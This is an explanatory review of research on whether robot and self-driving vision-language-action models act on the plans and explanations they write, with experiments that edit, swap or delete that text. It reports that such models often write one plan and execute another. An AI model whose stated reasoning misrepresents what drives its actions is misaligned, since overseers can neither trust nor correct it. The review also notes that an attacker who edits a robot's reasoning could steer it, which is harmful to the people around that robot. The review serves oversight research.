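A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output movements for a robot or vehicle. Some VLAs write a plan before they move. Their designers say a person can read the plan and correct it if necessary, but correcting it only helps if the robot's movements depend on it.

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, receives a camera image as image tokens and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl" as text. It outputs seven numbers: three to move the robot's hand, three to rotate it and one to open or close the gripper. The model divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and writes one token per number. If a sideways movement has a range of 2 cm, each interval covers about 0.08 mm. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the model runs again.

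Many newer models produce several consecutive movements at once, often by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in steps until they form a plausible sequence.

The model receives an image and an instruction, writes its reasoning, and then produces a movement. As in the other hybrid designs, it still has both inputs at that last step, so it can use either one directly and bypass the text. If someone tells the robot to pick up the soup and the soup is in view, it may not need a written plan to reach for it.

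A text-only pipeline would remove the direct path from image to movement, but it isn't practical for a robot arm. "Pick up the soup" doesn't specify the can's position to the nearest millimetre, and the right movement changes as the arm approaches. An overseer can realistically hope only that the text determines which object the robot handles and what it does with it, while the image guides the arm's movements.

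### Embodied chain of thought

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write text before it moves. They call this text an embodied chain of thought because it refers to the robot's own position and surroundings. For a robot that is already holding a carrot and has to put it in a red bowl, the text has six parts:

1. the task, restated in the model's own words;
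2. a plan, which is to go to the carrot, grasp it, go to the bowl and let go;
3. the current subtask, with a reason, which is to go to the bowl because the carrot is already in the gripper;
4. a movement in words, which is to move right because the bowl is on the right;
5. the gripper's position in the image, in pixels;
6. the names of the objects in view, with a box around each.

The researchers used other models to label more than 2.5 million moments of robot recordings, too many to label by hand. One VLM described each scene, and a detector drew boxes around the objects. A program compared the robot's recorded positions over the next four time steps and chose one of 729 stock phrases, such as "move left". Google's Gemini 1.0 then wrote the plan and subtasks to fit the instruction, the scene description and these phrases. The whole process took seven days.

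The labels therefore describe movements that had already happened. The movement phrase roughly describes the movement the model has to produce next, so training strongly encourages the model to rely on the phrase. The plan contains much less information about the next movement, and the model could learn to write sensible plans without using them much.

The researchers ran 314 trials per model on a real robot arm, mostly with unfamiliar objects, instructions or arrangements. These are the success rates with a camera position like the one in training and with a new one:

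| Model | Familiar view | New view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained on the same recordings | 44% | 30% |
| RT-2-X, a larger closed model | 47% | 48% |
| OpenVLA with written subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
| OpenVLA with the full text | 66% | 64% |

The full text raised OpenVLA's success rate by an average of 28 points. More than half of that gain came from the parts that refer to the scene and the robot.

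Reading the robot's text can also help explain a failure. In one trial, the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, and its text had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues caution that a model could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that text and movements often matched.

### Correcting a robot by editing its text

People could also correct the robot through its written reasoning. In a test on three of the hardest tasks, an operator could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's text to match the remark, and the robot used the rewritten text for the next five steps. The success rate rose from 32% to 80%. OpenVLA and RT-2-X, which write no reasoning, improved less when ChatGPT worked the same remarks into their instructions.

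Editing the text directly gives much better evidence than the success rates do that the robot's actions depend on that text. However, the edits always made the text more accurate, and a person chose when to make them. Zawalski and colleagues didn't test whether a false edit would lead the robot away from the right object.

### Handing a subgoal to a movement generator

A different design separates planning from movement more clearly. One part of the system writes a short subgoal, such as "pick up the soup", and a movement generator works on it until the next subgoal is due. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of models that work this way, including π0.5, a 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence. In the paper's formulation, the model writes a new subgoal from the image, the instruction and the previous subgoal. The movement generator then receives the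 current image, the original instruction and the new subgoal.

The movement generator therefore still receives the image and, in this formulation, the instruction as well. The subgoal is short and easy to check, but the movement generator could bypass it by using either input directly. It could still carry out the instruction even if the subgoal were wrong.

### Stopping the text early

Writing a plan before every movement is slow. OpenVLA generates seven tokens per movement, while the version with embodied chain of thought generates about 350. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, found that on average only 8.4% of the plan was new at each step. Their method reuses text from the previous step and generates, in parallel, all the parts of the new text and the movement. In simulation, this cut the time per step from about 5.0 seconds to 2.2, and to 0.7 in a version where the movement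 doesn't wait for the text to finish.

This speedup makes the model's text harder to interpret, because the model bases each movement on text it wrote earlier. The text it generates alongside a movement can't have influenced that movement, so an overseer who wants to know why the arm moved has to read the earlier text.

To check whether the faster method still depended on the text, Duan and colleagues introduced a score called action faithfulness. They stopped the model after each part of its text, made it output a movement at once, and compared this with the movement it made after the full text:

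$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

Here $A_i$ is the movement after the first $i$ parts, $A$ is the final movement, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. The researchers interpret a large distance as a sign that the model depended on the text it hadn't yet written. By this measure, the faster method was about as faithful as the original for most parts of the text, and the version that doesn't wait was generally less faithful.

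A large distance doesn't show that the content of the text mattered. Suppose a robot moves its hand 5 cm to the right after writing the full text, but only 1 cm if forced to move right after the plan, a distance of 4 cm. The robot may have moved further after the full text because it went on to write that the bowl was on the right. But the shorter movement may also be odd because the robot had never been trained to move halfway through its text. Telling these explanations apart would require changing "right" to "left" in the finished text and checking whether the hand goes left.

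Duan and colleagues found that the distance was notably low when the model wrote no text, meaning that its movement was close to the one it made after writing the full text. They suggest that this is because the model started out as OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning. But if the full text changes the movement so little, larger distances partway through the text may mostly reflect the interruption.

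A small distance is also ambiguous. If the image and the text both indicate a move to the right, the movement will hardly change as the text grows, even in a model that would follow the text if the two conflicted.

### Choosing the movement that fits the plan

Wu, Li and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that a robot can write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. In one of their examples, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the robot picks up the cream cheese. Their method, SEAL, checks the movements before the robot makes them:

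1. The model writes its next subgoal.
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements for that subgoal.
3. A simulator plays out each sequence.
4. GPT-4o compares a picture of each outcome with the subgoal and decides whether the robot has achieved it.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

They tested SEAL on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. The table compares it with the same model without the check, after training on their largest dataset:

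| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |
| New background and camera position | 25% | 45% |

The check can only choose among the movements the model proposes. With the smallest training dataset, it didn't help on new combinations (18% without it and 16% with it), probably because few of the ten candidates were any good.

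Generating and checking ten candidates took an average of 347 milliseconds per step, compared with 147 for one. Each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds but ran in the background, so the average doesn't show that delay. SEAL made its predictions using ten copies of the simulator in which the robot was being tested, so they were essentially perfect. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and either would sometimes predict incorrectly.

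Wu and colleagues call the gap between plan and outcome a lack of faithfulness, but they measure whether the outcome matches the plan. A robot whose movements depend entirely on its plan would fail their test if the soup can slipped from its grip, while one that ignored its plan would pass if it picked up the can for some other reason.

Even so, SEAL probably makes the complete system more faithful in the stricter sense. If someone changed the subgoal from soup to butter, GPT-4o should reject every candidate that picked up the soup. The text would then affect what the robot does even if the movement generator ignored it. GPT-4o would apply the same filter to a wrong subgoal, so an overseer would have good reason to concentrate on reading the subgoals.

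### Swapping the objects in a robot's text

Two experiments from 2026 changed a simulated robot's written reasoning while it was working. Both used DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that writes new reasoning before every chunk of ten movements.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) swapped object names in the robot's own text, in the instruction, or in both. For instance, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They then measured how often the robot still completed the original task. They chose ten tasks set in the same scene, so the robot couldn't work out what to do from the picture alone.

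| Instruction | Robot's text | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows show most clearly that the robot's movements depended on the text. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, but giving it the right text raised its success by 47.8 points, and it did better on all ten tasks.

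They also depended on the instruction. Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the right text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38 points below. When only the text was wrong, the robot still completed about three quarters of the tasks, despite its own false statement about which object to use. We have already seen VLMs disregard a false description when the image contradicts it.

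The evidence that the right text helped is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped. It replaced a wrong text, so some of the improvement may come from removing the wrong one. Trinh and colleagues didn't test the wrong instruction with no text. In the stove example, the words "turn on" might have been enough for the robot to choose the stove, since a cream cheese box can't be turned on. The replacement text also had duplicated markers around it, and they didn't measure how much the duplication alone affected success.

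Success rates also don't show what the robot did when it failed. Trinh and colleagues watched five attempts with swapped text. Three succeeded, and in the other two the robot went for the object named in the false text.

In an earlier run on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, swapping the objects in the text lowered the score by 19.3 points on the group in the table but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others, where the scene reveals more about the goal. Similarly, when models answer questions about images, text has more influence when the image gives less information about the answer.

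Robots also differ in how closely they follow their written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment called TRAP, which paired a robot's reasoning with an instruction for a different task. One model, GraspVLA, did what its reasoning described in 94.2% of trials and never followed the instruction. An overseer could correct that robot very effectively by editing its reasoning, but an attacker with access to the reasoning could control the robot the same way.

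### The same model with its text deleted

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with DeepThinkVLA. They kept the instruction correct and replaced the robot's text in 100 attempts at tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered lighting, textures and clutter.

| Text given to the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct text | 89% |
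| Wrong about whether it is holding the object | 87% |
| Wrong object names | 87% |
| Wrong locations | 88% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With 100 attempts, the test could have missed an effect of several points, but the results show no sign that true text helped or false text did harm. The text did change some movements. In about a fifth to a quarter of the chunks, the gripper received a different command from the one in the original run. But the changes weren't in the direction the text called for, and some probably arose because the arm was by then in a slightly different place.

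The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Karnik and colleagues always gave the robot a correct instruction, so it could do the task without the text. Trinh and colleagues found the large recovery in performance only when the instruction was wrong, and they chose tasks in which the wording mattered most. On other tasks they found a loss of 3 to 6 points, which is about the smallest effect detectable with 100 attempts. Object names seem to matter more than other content, since swapping them did the most damage of the seven kinds of corruption they tried.

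Karnik and colleagues also compared what the robot wrote with what its fingers did next. When the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, its fingers moved that way in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 mm in the remaining 76.1%. This lack of movement isn't necessarily a failure, because a robot that writes "pick up the cream cheese" may still be on its way there, with no reason to close its fingers during the next ten movements. Such a delay is less likely to explain movement in the wrong direction, which was more common than movement in the right direction. An overseer therefore can't rely on this robot's text to predict whether its gripper is about to open or close.

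### Better text without better behaviour

Karnik and colleagues had set out to improve the robot's text while it was being written. They trained a second model to read the unfinished text, look at the image and predict whether the finished text would be correct. When the prediction falls below a threshold, their method, TRUST, makes the more promising words likelier:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{\beta\,(g(w) - \bar{g})}$$

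Here $p(w)$ is the robot model's probability for a possible next word (strictly, a token), and $g(w)$ is the second model's score for how likely the text is to end up correct if it continues with that word. $\bar{g}$ is the average score of the ten most likely words, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.

TRUST raised the share of correct statements about what the robot was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, as judged by a VLM. The share of correct statements about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Yet the robot's success rate over 1,509 attempts went from 78.9% to 78.3%, because the correction turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. The same method did reduce collisions in a driving model, so the robot result can't be generalized to all VLAs.

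The text also matched the finger movements better. The fingers moved in the stated direction in 14.0% of cases, up from 9.0%, and in the opposite direction in 10.4%, down from 14.9%, but they moved about as often as before. The simplest explanation is that TRUST made the text a better description of what the robot was going to do anyway. If so, the text could still warn an overseer, but editing it would not help them change the robot's behaviour.

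### Training on text that the robot never writes

If DeepThinkVLA works as well without its text, why train a robot to write any? *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the original paper on embodied chain of thought, tested three possible reasons. Learning to write the text might teach the model to represent the scene better. The text might make the movements easier to learn at first, like a worked example. Or the additional tokens might simply give the model more computation before it moves.

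They trained a version of the model for each explanation:

- To test whether the model learns better representations, they trained it first on the text and then on the movements, or on both in parallel. In another version, called reasoning dropout, the text came before the movement in some training examples and was missing from others.
- To test whether the text works like a worked example, they showed it to the model during training without requiring the model to write it.
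- To test whether computation is what matters, they replaced the text with empty tokens.

Only the last version produced anything before moving when the researchers tested it, and its tokens had no content.

On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, the model with reasoning dropout succeeded about 90% of the time without writing any reasoning, about as often as the model that wrote its full reasoning. Training on the reasoning text first added 5.4 points over a model that never saw any reasoning, and the other uses of the text added less. The empty tokens didn't help, which is evidence against extra computation as the explanation for the gains.

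At least on these tasks, the benefit of embodied chain of thought came mostly from training. A robot can succeed more often because it learned to write plans, even if the plan it has just written doesn't affect its actions. The 28-point gain over OpenVLA that Zawalski and colleagues reported therefore doesn't show that the robot used its plans.

On a real robot, writing the text did seem to help, as the model with full reasoning remained the best. The versions that wrote nothing still clearly beat ordinary VLAs, and they ran about three times as fast as the full-reasoning model. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to write the text improves the model's representations, while attending to the text helps the model use them. This fits people's success in correcting the original model through its text. Developers who care about speed still have a good reason to leave the text out.

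### Reasoning that never becomes text

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, go further and replace the text with vectors that the model never turns into words. They argue that language is too coarse to control a robot. A subtask like "put the bowl in the drawer" stays the same through many chunks of movement, so it gives little guidance on which movement should come next. This may partly explain why the movements of DeepThinkVLA's fingers so seldom matched its text.

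Before moving, the model produces a small set of these vectors one after another instead of a plan that people could read, and all the movements in the sequence can use them. On two real robots, average success on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5. On a simulated benchmark with altered tasks and scenes, the average score rose from 58.0 to 64.0. The gains were largest when objects had moved or the goal had changed, which is when one would most expect a robot to need a plan.

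The researchers check the vectors during training by giving them to a second copy of the model, which changes more slowly and has to predict the right movements with them. They call this self-verification. It resembles the second pass in Vision-SR1, where the model had to answer from its own description without the image. But this copy also receives the image and the instruction, so it could predict the movements without relying much on the vectors. Even if it does use them, passing the check shows only that another model can read them.

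Without a written plan, an overseer could still use a method like SEAL to compare a movement's predicted outcome with the user's instruction. But the instruction usually describes the finished task. If the robot has been told to clear the table and is about to pick up a knife, the overseer would have no subgoal to compare that movement with.

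## A driving model's explanations compared with its steering

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are open driving VLAs that write a short explanation before they output a movement. A typical explanation is that the car should nudge left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the road. When NVIDIA released the latest version, it wrote that self-driving cars must make decisions in a way developers can "inspect, validate and trust". Anyone can inspect the explanation, but it is a reason to trust the car only if the steering depends on it.

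*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving model that receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. A VLM called Cosmos-Reason writes the explanation, and a separate decoder then produces a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. Each part of this sequence can draw on everything before it, so the images can affect the planned path directly as well as through the explanation.

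NVIDIA trained the model on examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good explanations, good paths and agreement between the two. NVIDIA reported up to 12% better planning in difficult situations than a version that outputs only a path. The experiments below use versions with about 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page lists a 34-billion-parameter successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026.

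### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues, one of whom also works at NVIDIA, distinguish useful reasoning from faithful reasoning. NVIDIA's 12% gain is evidence only that the reasoning is useful. A driving model, like the robots in the previous section, may benefit from written reasoning in training without relying on it to steer.

Some driving models seem to benefit little from written reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained models with different inputs and found that removing the reasoning hardly changed the quality of the planning, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route made planning much worse.

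Foutter and colleagues built a planner that writes a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a manoeuvre from a fixed list ($z_3$), such as "yield" combined with "lane keeping". It then outputs a path ($a$). In one of their examples, a fallen tree blocks the lane, the next lane is clear and the line between them is dashed, so the car should change lanes. If someone removed the tree from the picture, a faithful planner should drop this reasoning and drive straight on.

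In symbols, their strict condition, under which each step depends only on the one before it, is

$$p(z_1 \mid x)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

The image $x$ appears only in the first term. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right, even if the image would have led the planner to stay in its lane.

Taken literally, the condition is as impractical for a car as a text-only pipeline is for a robot arm, because "turn right" doesn't specify how far away the corner is. Overwriting the manoeuvre is still a good test of a looser version of the condition, in which the model gets such details from the image.

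### Why agreement isn't enough

Overwriting the text is hard to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues check whether the parts of a response agree. They argue that a planner that meets the strict condition would always pass these checks, but that passing them doesn't prove the condition holds.

Suppose a model uses only the image tokens to decide to brake for a red light. It also writes that the light is red, that the car must therefore stop, and that the manoeuvre is "stop". The description, reasons, manoeuvre and path all agree. But if "stop" were changed to "keep speed", the car would still brake, because the decision didn't depend on the text.

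The claim that faithful reasoning always passes also assumes that each step follows sensibly from the one it depends on. If a model misreads a red light as green, writes that it is green and drives on for that reason, it fails the check against the image even though its text is faithful. An overseer would want to catch that error, but a failed check doesn't by itself show that the model bypassed its text.

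### Better steering without better explanations

Before building their own planner, Foutter and colleagues checked whether Alpamayo's explanations and steering improve together. They ran two versions of the model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on the same 200 driving scenes. An annotator compared the two explanations for each scene and judged whether they fitted the picture. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the one the car had taken in the recording.

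The later version most reliably beat the earlier one on sideways position when its explanation was also better. But its path was often more accurate even when both explanations misdescribed the scene, or when the annotator preferred the earlier version's explanation. When the two explanations were of similar quality, the later version's gains in accuracy on distance along the road were similar whether or not the explanations fitted the scene.

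Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and steering inconclusive, which seems right. The 200 scenes fall into six categories, some of them small. The explanation may also still guide the steering when steering improves and the explanation doesn't change, since the model may have become better at turning the same stated manoeuvre into a path.

### Pinocchio's five checks

Other training methods compare only the end of the text with the path. *WorkDrive* (2026), for instance, rewards a model when its stated manoeuvre matches the direction the path curves, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors agreement while the model is running. Foutter and colleagues trained Pinocchio, a 4-billion-parameter VLM critic, to check the earlier steps as well, labelling each link as consistent or inconsistent.

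They trained it on examples from a pool of 40,000 records, each with an image, a text and a path. The pool had four equal parts:

- explanations that Gemini had written for recorded drives;
- the planner's own responses;
- records in which the researchers had swapped one part with that of another record;
- records in which Gemini had planted a subtle contradiction.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled the links using the front-camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed. To check these labels, four people labelled 100 records themselves.

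| Check | Gemini agreed with the majority | Agreement among the people | Pinocchio's accuracy against Gemini's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the image | 87% | 0.48 | 81% |
| Reasons fit the scene | 87% | 0.53 | 78% |
| Manoeuvre fits the reasons | 95% | 0.69 | 94% |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 88% | 0.60 | 88% |
| Path fits the reasons | 88% | 0.59 | 90% |

The first column of figures leaves out records on which the annotators split evenly. The second uses a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators agreed least about whether a description fitted the image, mostly because one of them differed from the other three. The last column gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases. It measures how well Pinocchio reproduces Gemini's judgment, which is only a fairly good substitute for a person's.

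The second check also differs from its definition. Foutter and colleagues define it as a comparison between the written description and the reasons, but they instruct Gemini to ignore the description and compare the reasons with the image. Suppose the reasons mention a pedestrian who is in the image but not in the description. This passes under Gemini's instructions but should fail under the strict condition, because the driving model must have got the pedestrian from something other than the description.

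During reinforcement learning, Pinocchio gives each link a probability $c_e$ of being consistent, and the reward is

$$r = -\text{error} + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log c_e + r_{\text{format}}$$

where the error is the average distance between the planner's path and the recorded one. The logarithm makes one bad link expensive. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.05, the sum falls to about −3.4, so four good links can't make up for a contradiction in the fifth.

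### Results on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained their planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. All the versions below started from the same model, which had learned only from examples. The researchers used Gemini to judge the consistency of each version's responses.

| Further training | Average path error | Description fits image | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits reasons | All five checks passed |
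|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.117 | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.169 | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped-text reward | 4.196 | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| VLM judge | 4.282 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent responses, but its path error was about 4% higher than that of the version rewarded only for accuracy. Its lead in consistency over the VLM judge, which compared each response with a reference explanation and path, comes from the links to the path. The VLM judge did better on the description and had a slightly lower path error.

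That lead is only 3.9 points, and 2.4 on a separate set of American scenes. Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemini also graded the final test, so the planner trained with Pinocchio may partly have learned to produce responses that Gemini rates well. The four annotators checked Gemini on the earlier records, not on responses from planners trained to score well with a critic. New human labels for those responses would be the obvious way to settle this.

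The second row shows that consistency can rise without any attempt to improve the reasoning. The reward for an accurate path ignored the text, yet the share of responses passing all five checks rose from 27.7% to 43.4%. If the text already described roughly what a sensible driver would do, a path closer to the recorded one would agree with it more often, even if the path depended on the text no more than before.

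The swapped-text reward comes closest to training for faithfulness in the strict sense. It compares the probability of the planner's own path given its own text $z$ with the probability of the same path given five texts $\tilde{z}_k$ that argue for other manoeuvres:

$$r_{\text{swap}} = \tanh\left(10\left[p(a \mid x, z) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p(a \mid x, \tilde{z}_k)\right]\right)$$

The planner gets a higher reward when the wrong text makes its path less likely, so training favours paths that depend on the text. This reward did no better on the consistency checks than the reward for accuracy. But those checks can't measure whether a path depends on the text, so the result doesn't show whether the method worked. Foutter and colleagues don't report overwriting the manoeuvre in any of their trained planners. That test would have shown whether this planner, or the one trained with Pinocchio,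 followed its text more closely.

### Adding a hazard to the picture

The researchers used Gemini to edit 66 of the German scenes to add a danger, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. They ran each model on the original and edited pictures, then used Gemini to compare the responses. It checked whether the text identified the hazard, whether the path changed sensibly, and whether the text, path and hazard were consistent with each other. Only full marks counted as a success. The numbers of scenes in brackets were calculated for this report from the published percentages.

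| Model | Text responded | Path responded | All fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% (12) | 31.8% (21) | 7.6% (5) |
| Planner trained with the VLM judge | 9.1% (6) | 21.2% (14) | 4.5% (3) |
| Planner rewarded for an accurate path | 16.7% (11) | 24.2% (16) | 4.5% (3) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% (11) | 15.4% (10) | 4.6% (3) |

Foutter and colleagues report the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is five scenes against three, which chance could easily produce. Alpamayo's percentages fit a total of 65 scenes, so one of its responses probably received no score.

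The path column gives better evidence that the Pinocchio planner reacts more to hazards, since it reacted in 21 scenes and Alpamayo in 10. But its text identified the hazard in only 12 scenes, so in at least nine the path changed sensibly while the text did not get a full score. Some of those texts may have mentioned the danger vaguely, but they would still have given an overseer a poor account of why the car braked or swerved.

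In other scenes, the explanation was right but the planned path didn't follow it. After Gemini added a cyclist to one picture, the planner rewarded for accuracy wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without braking, while the planner trained with Pinocchio did brake.

Gemini both made the pictures and judged the responses, and none of the models had trained on AI-edited pictures. Foutter and colleagues used human ratings of other edited scenes to refine Gemini's judging instructions, but they don't report how often its judgments agreed with people's under the final instructions. They describe the test as an indication of how robust the reasoning is, not a measure of driving ability.

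None of these tests put a planner in control of a real or simulated car. In an open-loop test like this one, the model plans a path from a recording, and its plan doesn't change what happens next in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the car would follow the planned path and the model would have to plan again from the car's new position, so small errors could build up. NVIDIA itself says open-loop tests are no longer sufficient for models that reason.

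In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed from the image the object that a model had named in its explanation, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the text responds to the image. The planned path didn't always change with the explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its explanation from nudging right to nudging left but planned almost the same path.

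### Overwriting the stated manoeuvre

Manalu and colleagues also ran the test that the strict condition requires. They kept the images the same, changed the decision in the model's own text and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. The table gives the result as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often, in unedited responses, the path ended on the side, left or right, that the text had stated.

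| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 4% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% | 14% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA, a driving model from another group, shows why agreement between a model's text and its path is weak evidence of faithfulness. Its path matched the direction stated in its text in 89% of cases, but replacing the stated decision with one from another scene hardly changed the path. Manalu and colleagues replaced only part of AutoVLA's longer text, so the remaining text may have kept the path from changing.

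Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to a changed decision, but its paths matched its stated direction no more often than a coin toss would. The match rate may be low partly because the researchers checked only whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's starting direction. On a road that bends left, a car can move slightly right within its lane and still end up on the left.

Even for Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision had a small effect, moving the end of the car's path an average of about 2 metres more than a paraphrase did. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 60 metres in six seconds, so changing "keep speed" to "stop" should move the endpoint by tens of metres. Many of the edits were much smaller changes, such as a nudge to the other side, but an average of 2 metres still suggests that the model seldom carried out a new decision in full.

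In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 in a single scene where a car was accelerating through a green light. They gave the model five contradictory explanations, including one for emergency braking and one for turning left, and its path stayed the same. *VLADriveBench* (2026) concluded, by contrast, that Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its driving, while the text of another model, ORION, has little influence.

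The disagreement is partly about what counts as influence. Manalu and colleagues also found Alpamayo 1.5 more sensitive than ORION to the content of its text, but they judged the effect weak compared with that of blanking the cameras. A result from one scene with a clear road and a green light doesn't rule out an effect in other scenes, particularly where the image is more ambiguous.

*VLADriveBench* also describes the trade-off already seen with false descriptions of images. A false statement about a pedestrian or a traffic light can change Alpamayo's path. ORION is better protected against such mistakes, but its text explains less about its driving.
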